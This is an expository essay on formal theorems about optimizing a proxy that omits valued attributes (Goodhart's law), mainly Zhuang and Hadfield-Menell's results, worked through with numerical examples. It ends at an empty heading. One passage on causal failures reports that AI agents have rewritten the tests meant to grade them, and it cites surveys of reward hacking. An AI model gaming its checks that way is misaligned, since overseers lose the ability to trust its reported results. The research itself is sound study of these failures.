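# Formal results on optimizing an objective that leaves out part of what is wanted

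## True objectives, proxies and degrees of harm

An optimizer is any process that searches for the outcomes that score highest under some function, such as a firm maximizing profit or a machine-learning system in training. The function seldom covers everything people care about. Test scores are easier to measure than education, and step counts are easier to measure than health, so people give the optimizer what they can measure. Over roughly the past decade, computer scientists, mathematicians and philosophers have proved theorems about the consequences. A typical theorem shows, under stated assumptions, how far the outcome falls short of what people wanted when an optimizer pursues a stand-in for the real objective. Most of this work comes from research on artificial intelligence, where optimizers may become very strong, but the same mathematics applies to a ministry or a university.

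### A department that counts papers

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth describes a university department that wants research success and measures it by counting publications. For a while, both the count and the research improve. But the staff have limited time, and the count leaves out whether a paper is significant or original. So they stop working on those qualities and publish many variations of one paper, which keeps raising the count while the research gets worse.

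In this example, research success is the true objective, the function that scores outcomes as the people concerned value them. The publication count is the proxy, the function the department optimizes instead. An attribute is a measurable aspect of the world that the true objective depends on, such as the number of papers or their significance. Significance is an omitted attribute because the proxy leaves it out. The feasible set contains the states of the world that resources and physics allow. For a department, the main limit is working hours. An attribute's floor is the lowest value it can take.

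Neth also gives a numerical model with two attributes, happiness and beauty, that applies equally well to the department. Let x be papers and y be significance, both at least zero, and let the true objective be x + y. A state is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so each additional unit of x or y uses up twice as much of the limit as the one before. The best feasible state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a true value of 6.64. A department that maximizes x alone reaches x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a true value of 4.25. Its regret, the best achievable true value minus the true value obtained, is about 2.4.

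The route there also matters. Suppose the department starts at x = y = 3 with some hours unused, and gives up as little significance as possible for each additional paper.

| Stage | Papers (x) | Significance (y) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare hours go into papers | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Papers begin to cost significance | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| The trade continues | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
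| The proxy reaches its maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The true value rises, falls back to its starting level and then keeps falling. A department that started at x = y = 2, with a true value of 4, would reach the same end point but be slightly better off than when it started.

Optimization pressure is how strongly the proxy shifts the choice of outcomes away from the starting point, and it grows with each row of the table. Other results express it in terms of probability. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, begin with a probability distribution over options, such as research papers or strategic plans, and keep only the top fraction by proxy score. Keeping the top 1% applies more pressure than keeping the top 10%. Many of the theorems describe the limit as pressure grows, and Neth points out that, without further assumptions about the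 path, we can't conclude from them how soon the damage occurs.

The publication count is a subset proxy, meaning it depends on only some of the valued attributes. If a department scored both papers and significance but weighted a paper at ten times its worth, it would be using a tradeoff proxy, which includes every valued attribute but gives them the wrong relative weights. Neth also mentions proxies based on something that nobody values for itself but that has been correlated with the valued thing in the past.

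### Earlier statements of the problem

The worry is much older than the theorems. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, wrote that a regularity found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He had seen something similar when a relation between money, incomes and interest rates that he had helped to estimate broke down within a couple of years, soon after the Bank gave up direct controls on credit. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that such regularities may be genuine but depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected. Also in 1975, the management scholar Steven Kerr published a catalogue of organizations that reward one thing and hope for another. The updated version, Kerr (1995), *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, observes that society hopes professors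 will teach well but rewards them almost entirely for research and publications. It also describes an insurance company that judged the accuracy of its claims staff by returned cheques and letters of complaint. Overpaid customers rarely wrote in, so new staff soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

The computer scientist Stuart Russell came closer to a mathematical statement in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He considered a system that optimizes a function of n variables when the objective depends on only k of them, and wrote that it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable, as it was for King Midas. In the department, n is 2, k is 1, and significance falls to its minimum. Much of the later mathematics is an attempt to find conditions under which Russell's claims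 hold without the hedges "often" and "may".

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law now usually means the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once somebody optimizes it. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four reasons this can happen.

- Regressional Goodhart: anyone who selects on an imperfect proxy also selects for the gap between proxy and target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) has the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Tall players do tend to be better, but the tallest is seldom the best.
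- Extremal Goodhart: optimization pushes into states unlike those in which people observed the relationship. A wind gauge may read low once the wind exceeds what its makers designed it for, so measured speed stops predicting damage in just the storms that matter.
- Causal Goodhart: somebody intervenes, and the intervention itself breaks the link. A teacher who drills general test-taking skills raises the scores on two tests and weakens the correlation between them.
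- Adversarial Goodhart: another agent with different goals exploits the measure. The standard story, which may not be true, is that the British in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

The theorems mainly concern the regressional and extremal variants of Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant note that selection pressure is enough to produce these variants, without any intervention in the causal structure. This suits a mathematical setting in which the true objective and the proxy are two fixed functions on the same set of states. Some results fit these categories only loosely. For example, the omitted-attribute theorem shows that when a proxy covering only some attributes is maximized, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. This looks most like extremal Goodhart, although the optimizer reallocates resources rather than only selecting from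 existing options.

The variants also differ in how worrying they are. *Embedded Agency* treats regressional Goodhart as the easiest to beat, since Bayes' rule can be used to adjust a high score for the luck it probably contains. If the noise is well behaved, the top-scoring candidate is still the best bet, though less impressive than its score suggests. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because it involves a sharp change in behaviour. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* disputes that Goodhart's law was originally about the regressional kind, which is a fair objection to putting the two under one name. Manheim and Garrabrant concede in a footnote that their categories do not match the original discussion. Even so, noise can lead to some of the worst results when extreme errors are common enough (heavy tails).

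The theorems mostly do not cover causal and adversarial failures, which matter in practice. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied language models that optimize against a learned score, and suggested answer length as a possible example of causal failure. Informative answers tend to be long, so the score may come to favour length, and optimization then yields longer answers that are no better. They thought their models were too weak to manipulate the score deliberately, and warned that the trends they measured might break down once models could. Agents have since been found to rewrite the tests meant to grade them, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) includes such cases in its survey of how AI systems exploit flawed training signals.

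### A scale of harm

Whether the department was harmed depends on what its final state is compared with. Neth distinguishes ideal proxy loss, which is the regret defined above, from actual proxy loss, which is the true value at the start minus the true value at the end. Regret is always at least as large as actual loss, since the best feasible state is at least as good as the starting one. The department that began at x = y = 2 has a regret of 2.4 and an actual loss of −0.25, which is a gain. The one that began at x = y = 3 has the same regret but an actual loss of 1.75. For an AI system, the starting point is usually a base policy, which is the behaviour before optimization, such as that of a model before further training.

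Four degrees of harm are worth keeping apart:

1. Short of the best: regret is positive, though the optimizer may have improved matters.
2. No better than the start: the proxy score has gone up and the true value has not.
3. Worse than the start: people would have done better to leave things alone.
4. Worst possible, or unboundedly bad: the true value sinks to the bottom of its range, or falls without limit where the range has no bottom.

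The worst possible state in Neth's model is an idle department, with x and y both at zero, and maximizing publications does not lead there. The floor on significance also limits the damage. If significance could fall to −10, with papers that actively mislead other researchers, maximizing publications would leave the department at a true value of about −5.7, and lower floors would give lower values.

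Researchers do not use the terms for these outcomes consistently. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, define their terms by how the expected true value changes as the proxy score rises towards its maximum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang define "weak" and "strong" by the correlation between proxy and true objective among the top scorers. Kwa and co-authors study training that penalizes a model for its KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another) from the base policy, and they call one way this penalty fails "catastrophic Goodhart".

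| Term | Used by | Meaning | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Majka and El-Mhamdi | The correlation vanishes but the true value still reaches its maximum | No harm |
| Weak | Majka and El-Mhamdi | The expected true value stays below some level short of its maximum | Short of the best, or lower |
| Weak | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | The correlation falls to about zero, so further optimization is useless | Anywhere from nearly the best to no better than the start |
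| Strong | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | The correlation turns negative, so further optimization does harm | Past the peak, perhaps still above the start |
| Strong | Majka and El-Mhamdi | The expected true value goes to its minimum | Worst possible |
| Infinite | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | The expected true value falls without limit | Unboundedly bad |
| Catastrophic | Kwa and co-authors | Proxy reward grows without limit while the true value is no better than the base policy's | No better than the start |

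El-Mhamdi and Hoang's term "weak" covers a wide range of outcomes because the average true value of the selected options can level off at any height. In one of their cases, the true value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and its average among the selected options stops changing beyond a certain optimization pressure. That average is close to 1 if the proxy's error is small, and about one half, the same as for a random pick, if the error is very large.

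Readers are most likely to misunderstand the word "catastrophic", which is used for different degrees of harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang apply it to their infinite case, in which the expected true value falls towards minus infinity even though the proxy's error averages zero and has the same modest variance at every level of the true objective. In Kwa and co-authors' sense, a catastrophe can leave everyone exactly as well off as they were before training. That may waste a lot of money, and it may be a serious failure if people were relying on the improvement, but it is two degrees milder on the scale.

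### Three kinds of claim

Theorems also differ in which proxies they cover. The weakest claim is that a bad proxy exists. This is trivial if any proxy is allowed, because maximizing the true objective multiplied by −1 produces the worst feasible state. Existence results become interesting when the proxy has to pass a test that would reasonably suggest it is safe. One example is El-Mhamdi and Hoang's infinite case, where the error looks harmless in its mean and variance. Another, as Majka and El-Mhamdi summarize it, is Kwa and co-authors' result that when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, there is always some policy with an arbitrarily high proxy reward, a low penalty and a low true reward. This does not show that training would find such a policy.

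A much stronger claim is that every proxy of a certain kind is bad. The omitted-attribute theorem, which Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved in 2020, covers every subset proxy, but only under certain assumptions. In Neth's restatement, the proxy must rise strictly with each attribute it includes, and raising any attribute must use up resources. Even then, it follows only that the omitted attributes end at their lowest possible values. Showing that this is harmful requires a further premise about how much those attributes matter and how low those values are.

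The claim most people want, that a bad proxy is likely, is the hardest to prove. Proving it requires a probability distribution over the proxies that people actually write down or train, and nobody has a good one. Russell's "often" is a claim of this kind, based on judgement. Kerr's catalogue does not settle the question either, since he picked his cases because they had gone wrong. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical study of how common heavy tails are in real applications, which is roughly the evidence needed to turn their theorems into statements about likelihood. Without that evidence, a proof that some proxy leads to disaster does not establish how likely a given proxy is to do so.

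All three kinds of claim apply to whatever function a system actually pursues, whether somebody wrote it down or the system learned it. Wang and colleagues describe the proxies in current AI training as "learned or engineered". Unit tests for computer code are an engineered proxy, while a reward model is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers by predicting what people would prefer. Their survey also lists the related problem of goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal other than the one its developers intended. If the system optimizes that goal, it is a proxy in the sense of the theorems, even though nobody wrote it down. The training reward and the system's learned goal can therefore be two different proxies for one true objective, and a result about one may not apply to the other.

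The condition that the system optimizes its proxy matters, because a system that pursues its proxy only weakly, or only in familiar situations, may never get near the limit that many of the theorems describe. Neth notes that modelling AI systems as utility maximizers is controversial, and sets the dispute aside.

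## The theorem on omitted attributes

The department's publication count left out significance, and significance fell to zero. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that this outcome does not depend on the details of the example. Readers tend to conflate two of the paper's results. Theorem 1 establishes where the omitted attributes end up and assumes little more than scarcity. Theorem 2 concerns how bad that outcome can be, and depends on the floors and on how the true objective and the cost of resources behave far from the present state.

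### The model

A state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute people care about. The true objective U gives every state a score, and a cost function C measures the resources a state uses up. Both functions are continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. A state is feasible if its cost is at most zero and every attribute is at or above its floor. The department's limit takes this form if C = 2ˣ + 2ʸ − 20.

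The proxy depends on J of the L attributes, where J < L. It too is continuous, and it is strictly increasing in each attribute it includes. It can otherwise have any shape, so it may weight the included attributes correctly or badly.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model optimization as a continuous path through the feasible set that starts at the present state and goes on for ever. The only condition on where the path goes is that, where possible, the proxy score must converge to its supremum, the smallest number that no feasible state's proxy score exceeds. The score can dip along the way, and the path can be fast or slow. Because the model treats the optimizer as a black box, the results hold for any algorithm that meets this condition, but they don't establish how long convergence takes.

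The path may also pass through any feasible state, which gives the optimizer a great deal of control over the world. In the reports that NeurIPS published for *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one of the four referees objected to this assumption because engineers build systems for limited tasks. A narrow system can still fit the model if the feasible set contains only the states that the system can bring about. An attribute's floor is then the lowest level to which that system can push it, which may be well above the lowest level that is physically possible.

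### Why omitted attributes end at their floors

Theorem 1 is short: if the path converges to some state, then every omitted attribute is at its floor in that state.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the path converged to a state in which some omitted attribute was still above its floor. Lowering that attribute slightly would leave the proxy score unchanged, because the proxy does not depend on it, but would reduce the cost, which rises strictly in every attribute. Some of the freed resources could then be used to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. Because the cost function is continuous, a small enough increase would keep the state feasible, and it would raise the proxy score. The path therefore did not converge to the highest feasible proxy score, which contradicts the condition on paths.

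Suppose the department's staff had settled at 4 papers and a significance of 2, which uses the limit of 20 exactly. Cutting significance to 1 frees 2 units of the limit, so papers can rise until 2ˣ = 18, which is x ≈ 4.17. The staff can keep trading significance for papers until significance reaches its floor of zero, at about (4.25, 0).

This argument does not involve the true objective, so the theorem is general but cannot show any harm on its own. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell comment that the result "is not surprising, and may not even be suboptimal". If the true objective were x + wy, where w is the value of a unit of significance measured in papers, then for any w below 1/19 the best feasible state would be (4.25, 0), and counting publications would do the department no harm.

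The theorem also requires the path to converge, and it might not. An included attribute may be able to rise forever, with each further increase using fewer resources, so that no state has the highest proxy score. Or several states may tie for the highest score, and the path may keep moving among them. In the second case, the omitted attributes still approach their floors if the feasible set is bounded and the proxy score converges to its supremum. Every state that the path keeps returning to must then have the highest proxy score, so the exchange argument applies to each of them.

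A more serious restriction is that cost must rise strictly in every attribute. One referee thought that the paper relied heavily on its strict-increase assumptions and that a quick reader could take the results to be more general than they are. Suppose the omitted attribute is how rested the staff are. Up to a point, rested people write more papers, so in that range cutting rest frees no resources and lowers the number of papers. A department that maximizes publications would therefore cut rest only to the level that produces the most papers, however little it cared about its staff. The theorem covers omitted attributes that compete with the included ones for resources at every level down to the floor.

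### How much harm follows

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call optimization u-costly, for any number u, if every path that brings the proxy score to its supremum and keeps it there ends with a true value of u or less. If a path only comes near the supremum again and again, its true value must keep returning to u or less. When u is the true value of the present state, u-costly optimization leaves people no better off than if they had done nothing.

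The condition for harm is that, for every number u, the states that cost at most zero and are worth at least u form a compact set, meaning one that includes its own boundary and fits inside some finite box. The condition does not involve the floors. Roughly, if you keep changing the world in any one direction, you eventually reach states that either cost too much or are worth less than u.

The department meets the condition. Neither x nor y can exceed log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32, because either one alone would then break the limit. If x + y is at least u, neither can be lower than u − 4.32. For u = 0, the acceptable states therefore lie in a box where x and y each range from −4.32 to 4.32. For any other u, the box has a different size but is still finite.

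Theorem 2 is an equivalence. The compactness condition holds if and only if the following is true:

1. for every number u,
2. for every continuous proxy that rises strictly in the attributes it includes and leaves out at least one,
3. and for every attribute k that this proxy omits,
4. there is a number B such that optimization is u-costly whenever the floor of k is below B.

The order matters. B comes last, so its value can depend on u, on the proxy and on the choice of k. It also depends on the floors of the other attributes, which the proof leaves where they are. One low floor is enough, and it can belong to any omitted attribute. (Neth's restatement has "some" omitted attribute here, which is a weaker claim.)

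The forward direction, from compactness to harm, reuses the exchange step. Fix u, the proxy and the omitted attribute k. Call a state acceptable if its cost is at most zero, it is worth at least u, and every attribute other than k is at or above its floor. If there are no acceptable states, every feasible state is worth less than u and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise the acceptable states form a compact set, and since the proxy is continuous, some acceptable state m has the highest proxy score among them.

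If the floor of attribute k is low enough, we can lower k slightly from its level in m and spend the freed resources on an included attribute. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy score than m. Since m has the highest proxy score of any acceptable state, the supremum of the proxy over the feasible set is higher than the score of any acceptable state. A path whose proxy score approaches that supremum must eventually stay above m's score, and from then on every state on it is unacceptable and worth less than u.

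The exchange works for any floor below m's level of attribute k, so that level can serve as B. For the department, with publications as the proxy, this gives numerical values.

| Value u | Most papers possible in a state worth at least u | Floor on significance below which the department ends up under u |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.00 | 2 |
| 4 | 4.26 | −0.26 |
| 0 | 4.32 | −4.32 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −104.32 |

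The second row shows that the department that started at x = y = 2, which gained slightly, came close to losing. It would have lost with any floor below −0.26.

The other direction of the theorem shows that compactness is necessary. If the condition fails for some u, there is an infinite sequence of feasible states, all worth at least u, in which some attribute tends to plus or minus infinity. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use these states to construct a proxy and a path along which the proxy score rises as far as it can while the true value keeps returning to at least u. Because the construction lets attributes grow or fall without limit, this half of the proof effectively does not use the floors.

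This guarantees only that some subset proxy is safe, so the failure of compactness does not show that a particular one is. Suppose the limit is x + y ≤ 10, so one unit of either attribute always trades for one unit of the other, and the true objective is 2x + y. Compactness fails here. If the proxy is x and y has a floor of −100, optimization ends at (110, −100), where the true objective is 120, and lower floors improve the outcome. If the proxy is y and x has a floor of −100, optimization ends at (−100, 110), where the true objective is −90, and lower floors make the outcome worse.

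### A family of worlds with lower and lower floors

In their abstract, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that optimizing any incomplete proxy indefinitely "leads to arbitrarily low overall utility". Here "arbitrarily low" describes a family of worlds that differ in the floors on their attributes. In any one world, every feasible state has each attribute at or above its floor, and the true objective rises in every attribute, so no feasible state can be worth less than the state with every attribute at its floor.

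In the department example, the best feasible state is still about (3.32, 3.32), worth 6.64, for any floor on significance below 3.32. Changing the floor within that range affects only where optimizing the proxy leads.

| Floor on significance | Papers at the end | True value at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2479 | 4.25 | 2.4 |
| −10 | 4.3219 | −5.68 | 12.3 |
| −100 | 4.3219 | −95.68 | 102.3 |
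| −1000 | 4.3219 | −995.68 | 1002.3 |

Lowering the floor from 0 to −10 raises the department's proxy, the publication score, by about 0.07 and lowers significance by 10 units. Lowering it further, from −10 to −1000, adds less than 0.0001 to the publication score and removes another 990 units of significance. Somebody who saw only the publication score could not tell a world with a true value of −6 from one with a true value of −996. The optimizer still makes the exchange, because the theorem assumes that it takes every gain, however small.

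The size of the harm therefore depends almost entirely on how low the floor is, which is an assumption about the world and not a result of the theorem. A referee made this point by summarizing the paper's main result as roughly the claim that an optimal agent does arbitrarily badly if the space contains an arbitrarily bad region. The published paper names a sufficiently low floor as one of two key criteria, but the supplementary material, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), mentions only compactness at the same point in the text. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research, listed low floors first among the conditions for harm, which seems the right emphasis.

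*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) states the result more strongly, saying that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found conditions under which "all proxies that are missing one attribute are catastrophic". It defines a proxy as catastrophic if the expected true value always goes to the bottom of its range as optimization gets stronger. The publication count does not meet that definition. With both floors at zero, the bottom of the range is 0, for an idle department, and the count leads to 4.25. The paper also defines a partial version, in which the expected true value ends at or below some level η short of the best, and the count is catastrophic in that sense with η = 4.25. Theorem 2 adds that lowering the floors can make η as low as you like. It does not follow that η gets close to the bottom of the range, because the included attributes finish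 high even when the omitted ones finish low.

### Diminishing returns

Compactness is hard to check in a real situation, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a condition that is easier to recognize. It uses what they call the sensitivity of an attribute, which is the rate at which the true value rises with that attribute, divided by the rate at which the cost rises with it. Sensitivity measures how much true value people get from the next small amount of resources spent on that attribute.

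In the department, the sensitivity of papers is 1/(2ˣ ln 2) and that of significance is 1/(2ʸ ln 2). At the best state both are about 0.14, because if they differed, moving hours from one to the other would help. At (4, 2) they are 0.09 for papers and 0.36 for significance, so an hour is worth four times as much spent on significance. At (4.25, 0) it is worth 19 times as much, and with a floor of −10 the final ratio is about 20,000 to 1. A publication-maximizing department keeps moving hours from significance to papers even as this ratio grows. The paper's remedies that revise the proxy as optimization proceeds depend on knowing these sensitivities.

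Proposition 1 gives three conditions that together guarantee compactness. First, each attribute's sensitivity must never increase as the attribute rises, and must tend to zero. Second, the true objective and the cost must each be a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, so that the value or cost of more papers does not depend on how significant they are. Third, raising any attribute by one unit must always cost at least some fixed positive amount.

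The reason is easiest to see if we measure each attribute by the resources it uses, which the Alignment Newsletter compares to money. Because the cost is a sum of separate terms, the total spent on all the attributes cannot exceed a fixed budget. The true objective becomes a sum of curves, one for each attribute. The slope of each curve is the sensitivity, so each curve flattens as spending rises. As money moves from an omitted attribute to an included one, each unit added raises the objective by less than the last, and the gain tends to zero. Each unit taken away reduces the objective by at least as much as the one before. Eventually the loss on every unit exceeds the gain, and the total falls without limit if the transfer can go on forever. The third condition ensures that it can, because giving up an attribute then always frees a worthwhile amount of money.

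One referee suggested that the results might be only "nonlinear warps" of versions with linear utility, but guessed that this was not quite true. The change of units confirms the guess. It turns the limit into a linear budget, but the true objective remains curved, and that curvature produces the harm. If every sensitivity were constant, each further shift of the budget would have the same effect on the true objective, and the example with 2x + y shows that a proxy could then be anything from excellent to terrible.

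Diminishing returns do not suffice without the third condition. If the department's limit stays the same but the true objective is 2^(x/2) + 2^(y/2), the sensitivities still decrease towards zero and both functions are still sums of separate terms. But once significance is low, reducing it further frees almost none of the limit and barely lowers the true objective. The best feasible state is worth 6.32. Maximizing publications gives 5.36 if the floor is 0, and never less than 4.47 however low the floor is, so the regret is positive but bounded.

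The original department also fails the third condition, because 2ʸ is nearly flat when y is very negative. It is still compact, as the box argument showed, because its true value keeps falling by one unit for every unit of significance lost. So the conditions in Proposition 1 are sufficient but not necessary. All of them hold when the limit is x + y ≤ 10 and the true objective is −2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ. The best state is then (5, 5), with a true value of about −0.06. Maximizing x lowers the true value to about −1 if y cannot go below 0, and to about −1024 if y cannot go below −10.

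Diminishing returns are a common assumption in economics and seem reasonable for most things people want. Separate terms are harder to defend, since the value of a paper's other qualities depends on whether it says anything new. But compactness can hold without separability, which is only part of the sufficient condition. Neth's more basic objection is that compactness rules out any true objective with a lower limit on how bad things can get.

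### The recommendation example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their theorems with a system that ranks posts or videos for users. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true objective is their sum. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

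The best feasible state has all four attributes at 5 and is worth 20. Optimizing a proxy that adds only revenue and engagement quality ends with each at 7.07 and diversity and well-being at 0, for a true value of 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the ranking starts out chronological or random, with high diversity and well-being. If each included attribute starts at 2 and each omitted one at 6, the true value starts at 16. The system first uses up spare attention, which can raise the true value to 19.5 without reducing diversity or well-being. It then reduces both to 0, and the true value falls to 14.1, which is 1.9 below where it started.

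That much agrees with the pattern in the paper, where the true value rises, levels off and then drops for every pair of included attributes. But the paper explains the pattern by applying Theorem 2, and the example does not quite meet the theorem's conditions. The model needs a cost that rises strictly in every attribute. A square rises only above zero, and below zero it gets larger as the attribute falls, so pushing well-being down to −5 uses as much attention as raising it to 5. The example fits the model only if the floors are at zero or higher, and then the harm is bounded. Even if we allow negative values, a system that maximizes the proxy gains nothing by lowering an omitted attribute below zero, so it stops there and the true value stays at 14.1.

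The harm can become arbitrarily large only if pushing diversity or well-being below zero frees attention for the included attributes. The cost function can be extended to allow this in several ways, with very different results. In one, each unit below zero frees one unit of the limit of 100. In another, the square changes sign, so going to −10 frees 100 units.

| Floor on diversity and well-being | Squared cost, as in the paper | One unit freed per unit below zero | Square with its sign reversed below zero |
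|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| −10 | 14.1 | −4.5 | 4.5 |
| −100 | 14.1 | −175.5 | 0.5 |

All three versions agree wherever the attributes are positive, which is the only region the designers are likely to have seen. In the middle column, compactness holds and the harm grows as the floor gets lower, as in the department. In the last column, compactness fails. States with revenue and engagement at M and the other two attributes at −M are feasible for every M and have a true value of 0, so the true value falls towards 0 but not below it.

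The case that best fits a real platform depends on whether the platform gains more by making its community actively hostile than by neglecting it. If hostility holds attention that the ranking can turn into revenue, the middle column applies and the floor matters a great deal. If it doesn't, the loss from leaving out diversity and well-being is at most 5.9 out of a possible 20.

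## When leaving something out does harm

Whether a platform gains by making its community hostile depends on the platform, and the theorems assume an answer. Some of the NeurIPS referees of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell thought that the paper assumed nearly everything. The referee who worried about its strict-increase assumptions also restated the theorems in prose to show how little they establish. In that restatement, Theorem 1 says that if moving in one direction opens up gains in other directions, an optimal agent moves as far as possible in that direction, and Theorem 2 is close to a tautology. A second referee found it obvious that one can easily construct examples where the user loses a lot when the objective covers only some attributes.

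The complaint is right about Theorem 1, which takes a few lines to prove if cost rises in every attribute. The second referee is right that one harmful example is easy to construct, but the theorem covers every subset proxy. I agree with the third referee, who welcomed a formal version of Russell's remark about unconstrained variables, because a result that follows quickly from its premises is still useful if people can check the premises. Five premises matter here: more of each attribute is always better, all attributes draw on the same budget, floors are low, the true objective has no lower bound, and the optimizer runs to the limit.

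### More is always better

Theorem 1 doesn't require the true objective to increase with every attribute, so, as Neth points out, it also covers proxies that people choose because they correlated with the true objective in the past. Suppose the department cares only about significance and counts papers because the two have gone together. Maximizing the count still reduces significance to its minimum, and this now minimizes the true objective too. Neth suggests that this explains why correlations disappear under optimization.

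Without the premise, increasing an attribute that the objective includes can also do harm. Suppose readers can't keep up with more than 3 papers, so the true objective is y − (x − 3)², with the department's usual limit of 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state has x ≈ 2.75 and y ≈ 3.73, for a true value of about 3.7, while maximizing publications gives about −1.6. About 1.5 of that shortfall comes from having too many papers, and looking for omitted attributes wouldn't reveal it because the objective already includes papers.

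The premise also fails when people want less of the omitted attribute, and in that case reducing it to its minimum can benefit them. For example, people may be glad to have as few committee meetings as possible.

### When attributes do not compete

The premise about a common budget matters more, as a numerical version of the case where rested staff write more papers shows. Let h be how rested they are, on a scale from 0 to 10, and suppose that the department can publish at most 10h − h² papers. The true value is x + 2h, where x is the number of papers. Maximizing publications gives 25 papers at h = 5, for a true value of 35. The best state is h = 6, with 24 papers and a true value of 36, so the regret is 1.

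The limit can be written as a cost, x − 10h + h² ≤ 0. This cost rises with rest only above h = 5, so the exchange argument applies only there. Maximizing publications therefore doesn't push rest below 5, even though the proxy doesn't include rest. A department that starts at h = 2 and publishes as much as it can raises the true objective from 20 to 35. Among departments that already publish as much as their level of rest allows, only those with h between 5 and 7 lose anything by maximizing publications, and they lose at most 1.

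If a unit of rest is worth w papers instead of 2, with w at most 10, the best level of rest is 5 + w/2 and the regret is w²/4. At w = 1 the regret is 0.25, and at w = 10 it is 25 out of a possible 100. So an omitted attribute's usefulness to the proxy protects it well if people value it only slightly for its own sake, but less well the more they value it.

The protection also lasts only as long as the optimizer needs the attribute. Suppose the department becomes able to hire temporary writers, which lets it publish up to 31 − h papers. The best true value rises from 36 to 41, at h = 10. But the maximum number of papers is now 31, at h = 0, so maximizing publications gives a true value of 31 instead of 35. The department's regret rises from 1 to 10, even though it can now publish more papers at every level of rest.

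Economists studied this question about people long before anyone asked it about AI systems. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) considers an employer who pays a worker for several tasks but can measure only some of them. Its results depend on whether the tasks compete for the worker's effort. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) defines tasks as substitutes if effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and as complements if it lowers that cost.

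Their main example is a teacher whose pupils take tests of basic skills. The tests don't measure higher-order thinking. Let B₁ and B₂ be the value of a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking. Let C₁₂ be how much effort on one raises the marginal cost of the other, and C₂₂ how fast the marginal cost of teaching thinking rises with effort on it. If the tests are free of noise, the best rate of pay for basic skills is

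B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂.

The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much effort on thinking the teacher gives up for each extra unit of effort on basic skills. With noisy tests and a teacher who dislikes risk, the best rate is this figure divided by a number greater than one. If B₁ and B₂ are both 1, the formula gives the following rates.

| C₁₂ / C₂₂ | What one more unit of effort on basic skills does to thinking | Best rate of pay for basic skills |
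|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Adds half a unit | 1.5 |
| 0 | Nothing | 1 |
| 0.5 | Removes half a unit | 0.5 |
| 1 | Removes a whole unit | 0 |

Rewarding the measured task reduces effort on the unmeasured one only when the two are substitutes. When they are complements, the school should reward test results more than it would if tests were all that mattered.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case very close to Theorem 1. A homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done with neither of these is worth nothing. The builder has a single stock of attention. Any bonus for finishing on time draws all of it away from the unmeasured qualities, so the best contract is a fixed wage, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. A fixed wage works because, in their model, people like working up to a point and will follow instructions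 when their pay doesn't depend on the result. The optimizer in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell has no such motivation, because it pursues only the proxy.

Their other remedy is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. In the department, this would mean splitting the limit of 20 into two limits of 10, with separate staff for papers and for significance. Maximizing papers then gives x = 3.32, and significance can still reach 3.32 too. The split has to be roughly right, though. A split of 16 to 4 allows only 4 papers and a significance of 2, for a true value of 6.

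*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies this lesson to AI objectives. A designer may think of getting coffee as a single task for a robot, but it also includes not harming the people in the break room. It is fairly easy to reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but hard to reward it for making room for other drivers. Making room takes time, so it competes with arriving quickly. Keeping the tyres in good condition is also easy to forget, but a car with bad tyres arrives late or not at all, so the reward for arriving quickly already encourages maintaining them.

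### High floors and bounded objectives

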